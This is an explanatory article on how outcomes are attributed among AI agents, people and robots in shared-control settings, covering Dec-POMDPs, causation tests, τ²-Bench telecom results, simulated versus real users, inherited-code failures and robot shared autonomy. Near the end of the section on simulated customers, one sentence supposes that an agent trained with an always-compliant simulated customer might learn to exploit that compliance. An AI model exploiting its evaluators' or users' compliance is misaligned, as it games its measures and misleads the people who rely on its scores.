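# Shared-Control Environments and the Attribution of Outcomes to an Agent's Choices

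## What does it mean to share control, and what is there to attribute?

In a shared-control environment, two or more actors can change the state that an outcome depends on. One of them may be an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, such as a chatbot that edits customer accounts or the controller of a robot arm. The others may be people or other programs. Attributing an outcome to an actor means working out how far it came from that actor's choices. Engineers do this to train and repair agents, and investigators do it after something has gone wrong.

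A support call to a telephone company shows, on a small scale, why outcomes are hard to attribute when control is shared. A customer travelling abroad has no mobile data. The support agent, an AI system, can open the company's records and enable roaming on the customer's line but has no access to the phone. The customer can turn off airplane mode or reboot the phone but cannot change the account. They exchange messages, each takes a few steps, and the data comes back. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on calls like this one and describes the setting as a dual-control environment because both sides have tools that act on a common state.

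Control engineers use "dual control" in an older sense, in which a single controller, with no second actor involved, steers an uncertain system while probing it to learn how it behaves. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) traces this sense to Alexander Feldbaum in 1960. It is still current, for example in Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026).

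### From one actor to two

The usual mathematical model of an agent on its own is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Over a fixed number of steps, the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Only the agent and chance affect the state in an MDP, so there is no question of who produced a reward, but it can still be hard to tell which of the agent's actions led to it.

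Now let the customer act too. The transition table becomes P(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the agent's action and b the customer's, and the reward becomes R(s, a, b). The effect of the agent's action is no longer a fixed quantity. If the customer picks action b in state s with probability q(b | s), then what the agent faces is an average over everything the customer might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

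Suppose data returns only when the agent enables roaming and the customer turns off airplane mode. If the customer finds the airplane mode switch 80% of the time, enabling roaming leads to working data 80% of the time, but with a flustered customer who finds it 30% of the time, the rate drops to 30%. The agent does the same thing in both calls, so any statistic on how well its action works partly reflects its customers.

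The formula also leaves something out, which is that each party sees only part of the situation. The agent can read the account but not the phone's status bar, and for the customer it is the other way round. A model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) define in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. For m actors it consists of:

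- a set of states S with a starting state s₀
- a set of actions for each actor
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which depend on the actions of all
- a single expected reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which also depends on the actions of all
- a set of possible observations Ωⁱ for each actor i
- observation probabilities O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′), the chance that the actors see o¹ to oᵐ after those actions have led to s′

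No actor observes the state directly, so each actor's policy maps the history of its own observations to an action. With one actor (m = 1), the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and if that actor also sees the whole state, it is an ordinary MDP. In the phone test, the state covers the account records, the phone's condition and the conversation log. Barres and colleagues count messages as actions, so saying "please switch off airplane mode" is an action, just as enabling roaming is.

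The extra actor makes the planning problem much harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more actors, deciding whether a good enough set of policies exists is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The box-pushing robots in their example would have to settle in advance what each should do while it cannot hear from the other.

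Two features of the Dec-POMDP matter for attribution. First, R is a single number for the whole group. It measures how well things went but not how much each actor contributed, so dividing the reward requires a rule from outside the model. Second, Bernstein and colleagues have one planner choose every actor's policy, as a programmer might for a pair of robots. But nobody chooses a customer's policy. A support agent can only influence it through what it writes, and exerting that influence is a large part of the agent's job.

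### Four ways to share

Roboticists have worked on shared control for decades, but according to *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), the term has no single definition across the fields that use it. In much of robotics it means only mixing commands. In its wider sense it covers at least four arrangements, which raise different problems for tracing an outcome to a choice.

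With **mixed commands**, a person and a machine each issue a command and the system carries out a blend. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula, u_final = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_AI, where α runs from 0 (all human) to 1 (all machine). If a driver steers 10 degrees left, the automation steers 20 degrees right, and α is one half, the wheels turn 5 degrees right, an angle neither party chose. We therefore need to distinguish the *chosen action*, which the agent's policy selected, from the *executed action*, which the system carried out. α may also change from moment to moment, for instance with the machine's confidence about what the person intends, so the two commands alone are not enough to reconstruct what happened.

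In an **override**, one actor's command replaces the other's. This is a blend in which the weight α can only be 0 or 1, and *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats all-or-none switching as such a special case. The executed action then comes from one actor, though not always the expected one. Systems differ in who can override. In most shared control, only the robot's controller may adjust the operator's input, according to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), which proposes a design where operator and controller can each overrule the other. Anyone who judges an agent from a record of executed actions alone will attribute the operator's corrections and mistakes to the agent.

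With **separate tools on one state**, the actors do different jobs at the same time or in turn, and their commands are never combined. A person positions a robotic hand while the robot regulates the force of its grip, or a driver steers while adaptive cruise control holds the speed. The support call is another example. It is clear who performed each action, but not how to attribute the result, because it needed several of the actions or could have come from any one of them.

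**Edits at different times.** Two actors change the same files or records, perhaps hours apart, and the problem appears when their changes are combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which two coding agents work on a program that reads prices from a database. One agent adds a cache that stores each price the program looks up, and adapts the existing update function to clear the stored price after a change. The other agent cannot see this work and adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database, which leaves the cache untouched. When that function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program keeps quoting 100. Each change is correct alone, and version control combines them without reporting a conflict.

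It is hard to know how common such failures are. Xia and colleagues constructed tasks around 12 helper functions in Django, a widely used web framework. In these tasks, one side changed a function while an agent relied on the old version, and 105 of 108 runs failed. In 834 runs on pairs of changes from Django's history, they found one failure. But the first set of tasks was constructed, and the historical changes had been through human review, which may have removed clashes, so neither figure estimates how often agents working in parallel today fail this way. Agents' changes do often overlap. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4% of the code changes AI agents submitted overlapped in time with others. It also replayed the merges of 747 pairs and found conflicts in the text of the code in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents.

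Software does not detect every conflict. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, one agent rewrote a class and erased functions that the other had added to the same region, yet the merge reported zero conflicts. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct conflicts from stale dependencies, which helps in tracing an outcome to an agent's choices. A direct conflict occurs when someone else has changed the file that an agent is about to write. A stale dependency occurs when the change is instead to another file that the agent has read and relied on. The agent may then make an edit that was right when it read that file but wrong by the time it wrote. Whether this counts as the agent's error depends on whether it could have checked the file again.

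### What "who did it?" can mean

People who ask who fixed the phone, or who broke the program, may want to know different things. An engineer training an agent wants to know which actions it should take more often. This is *credit assignment*, and an answer is useful if it improves the agent's future behaviour, regardless of what anyone deserves. An engineer investigating a fault wants a *causal explanation* of one past event, usually to repair something. A customer with a complaint, or a judge, wants to know who is *responsible*, meaning who should answer for the result.

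The legal philosopher Tony Honoré similarly distinguishes three uses of the word "cause" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005): to supply predictions and recipes, to explain what has happened, and to fix the extent of an agent's responsibility. The comparison with machine learning is loose, since a training algorithm needs no concept of cause, but there too an answer that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

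If an agent on a support call recommends a factory reset, the customer may carry it out and lose the only copies of some photographs. Training should make the recommendation rarer, and the customer's part hardly matters because training changes only the agent. A causal explanation would mention both the reset and the missing backup, and might stress one or the other depending on what the company can change. Judging responsibility involves further questions, such as whether the company had a duty to warn the customer. Honoré points out that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for what an employee did, while a burglar who is cut by the window he breaks will probably get nothing from the householder. Honoré adds that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. On that view, an AI agent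 can be among the causes of a loss but cannot be legally responsible for it.

Researchers in AI often use "responsibility" in a narrower sense. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) defines it as the extent to which an agent's actions were pivotal for an outcome, expressed as a number. *Causal responsibility* is the better name for this, because it leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

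### Two phone calls

Two simplified calls make the problem precise enough to calculate. In both, the agent and the customer can each take one step or do nothing.

In the AND case, data returns only if both the agent enables roaming and the customer turns off airplane mode. In the OR case, the line has hung, and either a remote reset by the agent or a reboot by the customer will clear it.

| Agent takes its step | Customer takes theirs | Data in the AND case | Data in the OR case |
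|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Barres and colleagues check that each task counts as solved only when every fix is in place, so their multi-step calls follow the AND pattern. Real support work surely also includes many calls where one fix makes others unnecessary. Restarting a device is popular advice for this reason.

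Suppose both parties take their step and the data comes back. The natural way to find out what the agent contributed is to ask what would have happened if it had done nothing. Lawyers call this the but-for test. *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore's current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. The test works fairly well in the AND case. Without roaming there is no data, so the agent made the difference. The same is true of the customer, so each can claim full credit for the same success, but the test does identify the steps that mattered.

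In the OR case, either the agent's reset or the customer's reboot would have restored the data on its own. If only one of them had done nothing, the data would still have come back, so neither appears to have contributed anything. But if both took this as advice and skipped their steps, the data would not come back.

In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl illustrate this pair of cases with two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. In one version both matches are needed to burn it down (the AND case), and in the other either is enough (the OR case). Moore reports that when each of two culpable acts was sufficient for the harm, the law universally holds both actors liable, whatever the but-for test implies. Halpern and others have repaired the test in several ways. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains one, which is to ask whether the fire would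 have depended on the match if lightning had not also struck. In the phone case, the reset then counts as a cause because it would have made the difference if the customer had not rebooted. Later definitions differ on whether each step is a cause or only the two together. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern defends the latter view, partly because it keeps the OR case distinct from the AND case.

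Timing complicates attribution further. If the reset restored the data a minute before the customer rebooted, most people would say that the agent fixed the phone and the reboot was superfluous. The but-for test still gives the agent no credit, because the reboot would have fixed the phone anyway. In another version of this puzzle, two children throw rocks at the same bottle. Triantafyllou and Radanovic replace the children with an autopilot and the human driver who oversees it. To keep the OR case simple, we can assume that both steps take effect at the same moment.

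Lightning does not influence what an arsonist does, but support agents routinely ask customers to reboot their phones. This makes "the agent had done nothing" ambiguous. If it means only that the agent had not reset the line, the customer still reboots and the agent's contribution is nil. If it means that the agent had also said nothing, the customer might never have thought of rebooting, in which case the phone works because of the agent. The account and the phone are in the same state either way, so inspecting them cannot settle which comparison is right.

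## How much worse do AI agents do when the user also acts?

In June 2025, two OpenAI models' success rates on telephone-support tasks were 18 and 25 percentage points lower when a customer operated the phone than when the models could operate it themselves. The best models now solve about 99% of such tasks with the customer involved, so sharing control has almost no effect on performance in this test. But the customers in this test are unusually cooperative language models. Agents do worse with real people, and worse still when they have to build on code from an earlier session.

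### A test with two sets of tools

The telephone tasks belong to τ²-Bench, which Barres and colleagues later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records. The customer has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for checking things such as the signal and half for changing settings. A language model called the *user simulator*, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, plays the customer.

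Barres and colleagues instruct the simulator to use a tool only if the agent has asked it to, so the phone would have stayed as it was if the agent had said nothing. Any repair on the phone therefore results from something the agent wrote, and it is reasonable to credit the agent with it. Doing so would be less reasonable with real customers, because some will restart the phone without being asked.

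A program assembles the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it (for example, by switching on airplane mode), the tool calls that repair it, and usually a check that the repair has worked. The faults are sorted into 15 groups of alternatives, and each task includes at most one fault from each group. This yields 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114 with two to nine faults each. Since the program has the repair for every fault, it can confirm in advance that a task is solvable.

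In one task, a customer has had no service for several hours because his phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent passes if the phone shows that it is connected at the end of the conversation. The telecom tasks are scored only on the final state, regardless of who found the fault, how many mistakes the two made or how annoyed the customer became. The score therefore depends on both the agent and the customer, but the benchmark reports it as the agent's.

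### The fall, and what became of it

Barres and colleagues ran the tasks in three modes. In the normal mode, the agent and the customer each have their own tools and have to talk to each other. In the no-user mode, there is no customer, and the agent gets all the tools and a written summary of the problem. In the known-plan mode, there is a customer, but the agent receives the full list of tool calls that will solve the task, including the customer's, and only has to get them carried out.

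GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in normal mode, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, solved 42%. Without a customer, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher. Both also improved when they had the plan, o4-mini by more. So the models had trouble working out what to do, as well as getting the customer to do it.

In normal mode, the agents' success rate was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working alone raised their scores by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones. Adding less than 20 points to a score near zero means that the agents failed most of the long tasks even when they controlled every tool.

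These were models from early 2025, and their successors quickly improved. Two months after the benchmark came out, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported a telecom score of 96.7%. GPT-5.2 reached 98.7%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 98.0%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, lists two models at 99.1%.

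When an agent scores 99%, removing the customer could add at most one point. The drop in 2025 was therefore a weakness of particular models, not a lasting effect of shared control. Current agents can guide a cooperative customer, in writing, through a fixed set of phone faults for which they have a manual.

Agents do worse when they have to hold the conversation aloud. *τ-Voice*, a companion benchmark from 2026, tests this with 278 customer-service tasks. With background noise and varied accents, agents kept only 30% to 45% of the capability they show in text. That gap is closing too. Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had, in about eight months, closed most of the gap with text models that do not reason before responding.

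### What the no-user mode takes away

The 18- and 25-point differences are not the effect of shared control alone. Barres and colleagues describe the comparison as showing the impact of dual control "and the associated communication overhead". Removing the customer changes at least three things besides who takes the actions.

The agent gets a written ticket with John Smith's name, number and symptoms, and the condition under which he will consider the problem solved. In the normal mode, the agent has to get all of this from him.

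Without a user, the agent also sees the phone directly. In a sample run of the normal mode, the agent asked the user, John Smith, whether airplane mode was on and whether he could see any signal bars. He checked the phone and got a full status report, which also listed the SIM card as invalid. He answered the two questions but didn't mention the SIM, so the agent had to ask about it later. In the no-user run, the agent read the whole report itself.

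Finally, removing the simulator also removes its mistakes. Having to choose among 43 tools instead of 13 makes the task harder for the agent, but this is unlikely to outweigh the other changes.

Conversation by itself can change success rates by this much. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) gave coding agents 500 real software problems but replaced each full problem description with a vague opening request. A simulated user knew the details and would supply them if asked, but could not touch the code, so control was never shared. GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of the problems with a standard agent program and 58.8% with one that prompted it to list what it did not yet know and ask about it. Averaged over four models, success rose from 32.9% to 46.9%. These tasks differ from the telephone calls, so we cannot subtract one effect from the other. But better questioning alone raised GPT-5-mini's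 success rate by 24.5 points, so it is hard to attribute the 18 or 25 points to shared control itself.

A cleaner comparison would keep the ticket and the conversation the same and change only who operates the phone, but none of the three modes does that.

### When the customer makes the mistake

An agent can do everything right and still fail because the simulated customer misreads its own instructions, invents a request or hangs up too early. To measure how often this happens, Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts. The annotators classified the customer's errors as harmless or critical, where a critical error made success impossible. The table shows their counts and GPT-4.1's success rates. In the airline and retail tasks, the customer can talk but has no tools.

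| Tasks | Conversations read | Any customer error | Critical customer error | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% | 56% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% | 74% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% | 34% |

(The caption of the original table says that telecom had no critical errors, but the table itself and the text both give 6%, or three conversations.)

The final state does not record whose error it was, so the benchmark counts these failures against the agent. They make up a larger share of the failures when the agent is good. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of the retail tasks. If 12% of all retail conversations were impossible to win, then nearly half of its retail failures include a customer mistake that no agent could have repaired. The same calculation gives about 30% for airline and 9% for telecom. The samples are small and these shares are rough, but a difference between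 two good agents' retail scores may reflect chance differences in the customer's mistakes rather than in the agents' ability.

Critical errors matter less for the telecom fall, where they could account for at most about 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 points. Barres and colleagues credit the tools for the low rate of critical errors in telecom. A simulated customer who must check a mock phone before answering has less room to make things up than one who works only from a written description.

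If 6% of telecom conversations were lost whatever the agent did, no agent could average more than 94%, but GPT-5 scored 96.7%. The 6% is three conversations out of 50, which may be an unlucky sample, and later testers may have used a different simulator. A better agent may also provoke fewer customer mistakes by giving clearer instructions one at a time. In that case, the agent was partly responsible for some of the customer's errors, and a count that attributes each error only to whoever made it will miss this.

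### Simulated customers and real ones

Even a simulator that makes no mistakes may be a poor substitute for a person. Two studies from 2026 checked this on the retail and airline tasks that make up τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers report gaps of about nine points as progress, but here the agent was the same. Results varied by three or four points between repeated runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

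They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer on 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below the simulated average of 50% across these levels. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, and only 39.0% of the time where three of the five had succeeded. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. The simulator probably doesn't account for all of this difference, because five runs are few, and a task that happens to fail five times will often do better on the next attempts with any customer.

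Their comparison between groups of people does not have this weakness, because everyone drew from the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference of about 11 points.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

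Differences in the conversations may explain why people are harder for agents to deal with than simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tend to give names and order numbers before anyone asks, and they seldom get annoyed. Making them more lifelike is not simple. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

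Automatic checks may also misjudge success. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that one check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. That check requires an exact match with an expected database. The telecom check tests only for outcomes such as whether the phone is connected, so its results probably differ from customers' judgments less often.

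Seshadri and colleagues also found that agents caused a larger share of failures with simulated customers than with real ones. They read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure. They attributed 48.9% of failures with simulated customers to the agent and 40.0% to the customer, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% for real customers. An engineer who looked only at simulated failures would conclude that the agent mostly needs to execute its steps more accurately, when the more common problem with real customers is that they are vague, misunderstand or do half of what the agent asks.

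But whether the customer caused a failure depends on what we expect of the agent. If a customer forgets to mention one of two items to be returned, one reader will blame the customer and another will blame the agent for not asking whether that was everything. The percentages depend on how the researchers judged such cases.

Neither study had a real person operate a phone. That matters for the 99%, because a simulated customer who decides to reseat the SIM card calls a function and the card is reseated, whereas a real one may press the wrong switch or report having rebooted after only turning the screen off. Barres and colleagues found that agents did worse when the simulator played an anxious retired librarian than when it played a patient office administrator, which hints at this problem. Real customers would probably lower the telecom scores by more than they did the retail scores, since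 they would have more to get wrong. An agent trained with a customer who always complies might even learn to exploit that compliance.

### Starting from what someone else left

When actors edit the same code at different times, an agent may fail because of the code it inherits. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers agents' performance.

They collected 100 chains of real bugs (304 bugs in total) from 54 Python projects. Nearly every chain has three bugs, in the order the projects' maintainers fixed them, and the fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. The agent works through a chain under two main conditions. In the clean condition, it starts each bug from code that contains the maintainers' fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the inherited condition, it starts from whatever code its earlier attempts left behind, in a new session with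 no memory of them. A bug counts as fixed if the agent's code passes that bug's tests.

Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs from clean code and 36.5% from inherited code. These are averages over seven models, each tested with three ways of handling a long working record, and all 21 combinations did worse with inherited code. GPT-5.5, which scores 98% on the telephone calls, fell from 69.1% to 49.0% in its best combination.

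The first bug in a chain has no predecessors, so the two conditions are identical there, and GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs in one and 62.5% in the other. It fixed 75.9% of third bugs when it started from clean code and 28.2% when it started from inherited code. Third bugs are evidently no harder in themselves, so the difference has to come from the code the agent started with.

The same model makes the earlier edits in this experiment, but for attribution the difference from sharing control with a colleague is small, because the session that fails did not choose those edits and has no record of them. Jin and colleagues also tried a third condition in which the agent kept its full conversation from one bug to the next. On average this hardly helped (36.9%), though GPT-5.5 gained almost five points. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov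 and Nijkamp, 2026) accordingly classes ChainSWE as an experiment on the state of the environment, not on what the agent has seen and said.

Jin and colleagues apply a version of the but-for test to single failures. If the agent fails to fix a bug when starting from inherited code but fixes the same bug when starting from clean code, they call the failure a *chain error*. By this measure, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were chain errors. The overall percentage is more reliable than the label on any one failure, since a model can fix a bug on one run and miss it on the next under the same conditions. This randomness also affects replaying a run to test a single failure.

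Among the chain errors that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, an earlier session had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. For example, the maintainers of MONAI, a medical imaging library, fixed one bug by editing five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later session made a correct change to the right file but failed its test because the test relied on the missing edits to the other three files.

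The agent in the earlier session did not necessarily make a mistake. The clean condition supplies the maintainers' code, which the later tests were written for, so a different but sensible repair of the first bug can also lead to a failure on the third. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that in a small portion of chains, the requirements of later tests could not be inferred from the earlier bug reports. In those cases, the clean condition shows that the outcome depended on the earlier edits, but the agent that made them could not have known this.

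## What happens when a person's and a robot's commands are mixed?

In the support calls and the coding tasks, it was clear who had taken each action. It is much less clear when a person and a robot move the same arm at the same time, which roboticists call *shared autonomy*. One use is to help people with paralysis eat or pick things up with a robot arm. Steering such an arm without help, known as *teleoperation*, is slow because the arm can move and turn in six ways, but a joystick may control only two at a time, and the user has to press a button to switch to another two.

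### From a joystick to a movement

Many times a second, the robot's program estimates which object the person wants, computes a command for reaching it, and combines that command with the person's.

For the estimate, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, assume that people steer fairly efficiently, so an input is more probable the better it serves the person's goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal g after a series of inputs u at arm positions x:

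p(g | u₁, …, u_t) ∝ p(g) · p(u₁ | x₁, g) · … · p(u_t | x_t, g)

Suppose a cup stands on the left and a bottle on the right, and a person is equally likely to want either. If someone who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.6, and someone who wants the bottle pushes left with probability 0.2, one push to the left raises the probability that the person wants the cup from 50% to 75%. A second push to the left raises it to 90%.

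The program then works out how to reach the cup and blends the two commands, which here are gripper velocities, using the same weighted average as in the steering example: u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot. When α depends on the program's confidence, a simple measure of that confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest object and D is the distance beyond which the robot gives no help.

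### One movement, many pairs of commands

Suppose a recording shows the gripper moving right at 4 cm per second. Each row of this table would produce that movement (negative numbers mean left).

| Person's command (cm/s) | Robot's command (cm/s) | α |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.8 |

For any command h from the person and any α above 0, a robot command of (4 − (1 − α)h)/α gives the same result. Speed limits narrow the range but still leave infinitely many pairs of commands. The movement alone therefore cannot show what each contributed, or even whether their commands were in opposite directions.

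If the system also records both commands and α, we can divide the velocity between the person and the robot. In the fourth row, the person contributed 5 cm per second and the robot subtracted 1. But this divides the movement at one instant, not the outcome. The robot's command depends on what the program inferred from the person's earlier inputs, and the person's next input depends on where the arm has gone, so a different push at the start could change all the movement that follows.

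Blending can also cause a failure that neither party would have caused alone. If the robot steers left around an obstacle and the person steers right, averaging their commands may lead straight into it. Under the but-for test, each command caused the collision, because the other alone would have avoided the obstacle. But both commands were sensible, and the fault is in the rule that averaged them.

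Some systems switch control instead of mixing it. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people operate two pairs of robot arms. When video of the operator's face, heart signals and arm movements indicated stress, fatigue or frustration for a full second, the program took over one pair and gave the episode an identifier. This makes it clear who commanded each pair at any moment. But the operator's state triggered the takeover, so the robot's actions were still not independent of the person's.

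### Helping before the goal is known

Blending usually waits until the program is fairly sure of the goal. Javdani and colleagues wanted the robot to help earlier, so they treated the goal as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP. Solving that model exactly takes too much computation, and they approximate it with *hindsight optimisation*. For each goal, the program computes the cost Q_g(x, u, a) of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, as if it already knew that g was the goal. It then chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

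a* = argmin_a Σ_g p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

If there are three bites of food on a plate, pointing the fork down helps with picking up any of them, so the robot can do this before it knows which bite the person wants. The approximation assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish at the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because people reveal their goal anyway as they keep steering. Their system adds the robot's motion to the person's instead of averaging the two, but this makes it no easier to tell from the arm's movement what each contributed.

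In a test of hindsight optimisation, 23 people each tried to spear bites of food five times under each of four kinds of control: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and a fully autonomous robot. People were faster and succeeded significantly more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or teleoperation. The autonomous robot was faster still but no more successful. It also chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

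Blending was no faster or more successful than teleoperation, probably because its help came too late. The hard part was turning the fork, and the program could not identify which bite people wanted until they had turned it themselves. Blending gave no help 69% of the time, and its help began after 29.4 seconds on average. With hindsight optimisation, the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds.

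People felt less in control the more the robot did. They still ranked hindsight optimisation above blending, though not significantly above teleoperation. In an easier task, ten people with experience in robotics each picked up three objects with hindsight optimisation and with blending. Hindsight optimisation was again faster and needed less joystick movement, but the participants felt more in control with blending and, if anything, preferred it.

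In a third study, the person and the robot had separate bodies. Each of 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. With hindsight optimisation, the robot's hand never came within 8 cm of the person's, whereas a robot that acted on a single prediction came that close 0.44% of the time. Trials took longer with hindsight optimisation, at 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6.

### When people adapt to the help

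Once the robot starts helping, one way the program can misjudge the person's goal is by treating the robot's own movements as evidence of it. Suppose the program estimates the goal from the arm's position, and the robot has moved the arm towards a cup. The cup will then seem a more likely goal, and the robot will move towards it with even more confidence. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by estimating the goal from the person's inputs alone.

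Other systems do infer what a person wants from the robot's position. *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-day test of a robot with Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia, who steered it with head movements. The program treats the object nearest the gripper as the one he wants, regardless of whether he or the program moved the gripper there. Evans could limit the risk of error by choosing when to switch on the assistance, which controlled only some of the joints. The assistance reduced his time and effort, and he still felt in control.

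The second problem is that people change their inputs in response to the robot's help, and this happens even if the program uses only the person's inputs. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if the robot were not acting, but one participant in the grasping study never used one direction of the joystick in any of three trials with hindsight optimisation, because the robot was already moving the right way. Others pushed against the robot. If the robot overshoots the cup, a person who wants the cup will push back to the right, and the program will count this as evidence for the bottle. If the person lets go because the robot is doing well, the probabilities stay the same, although letting go is a good sign that the robot has the right goal.

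People's behavior also depends on whether they can tell what the program has inferred. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people who cannot tell will keep steering when they no longer need to, or notice a mistake only after the robot has gone well off course. The robot can show its estimate through clearer movements, on a screen or by speech. In some cars, the driver and the automation turn the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing. But *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) found that people give different inputs once the robot shows them its estimate, so the program has to interpret those inputs differently.

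The robot may even change the goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a person steers towards one bottle while the robot's program rates another as better. The program estimates how willing the person is to adapt. If they seem willing, the robot keeps steering towards its own choice, and otherwise it follows theirs. If the person gives in, their final inputs will match the robot's, and only the earlier ones will show that they wanted a different bottle.

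A person's inputs can be misleading even without any adaptation. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) points out that people with motor impairments are more likely to give commands by accident. The command they intended, the one they gave and the one the robot carried out may all differ.

### An AI copilot for brain signals

This gap between intention and command is especially wide in brain-computer interfaces. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity through the scalp, which gives a weak and noisy signal. Three participants had no impairment, and a fourth was paralysed from the waist down. He tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and a decoder turned the signals into cursor movements.

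An AI copilot estimated which target he was aiming for and pulled the cursor towards it. Lee and colleagues trained the copilot on simulated brain signals, but it also worked with real people. That was not guaranteed. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes choosing a model of the human as a central difficulty in training copilots.

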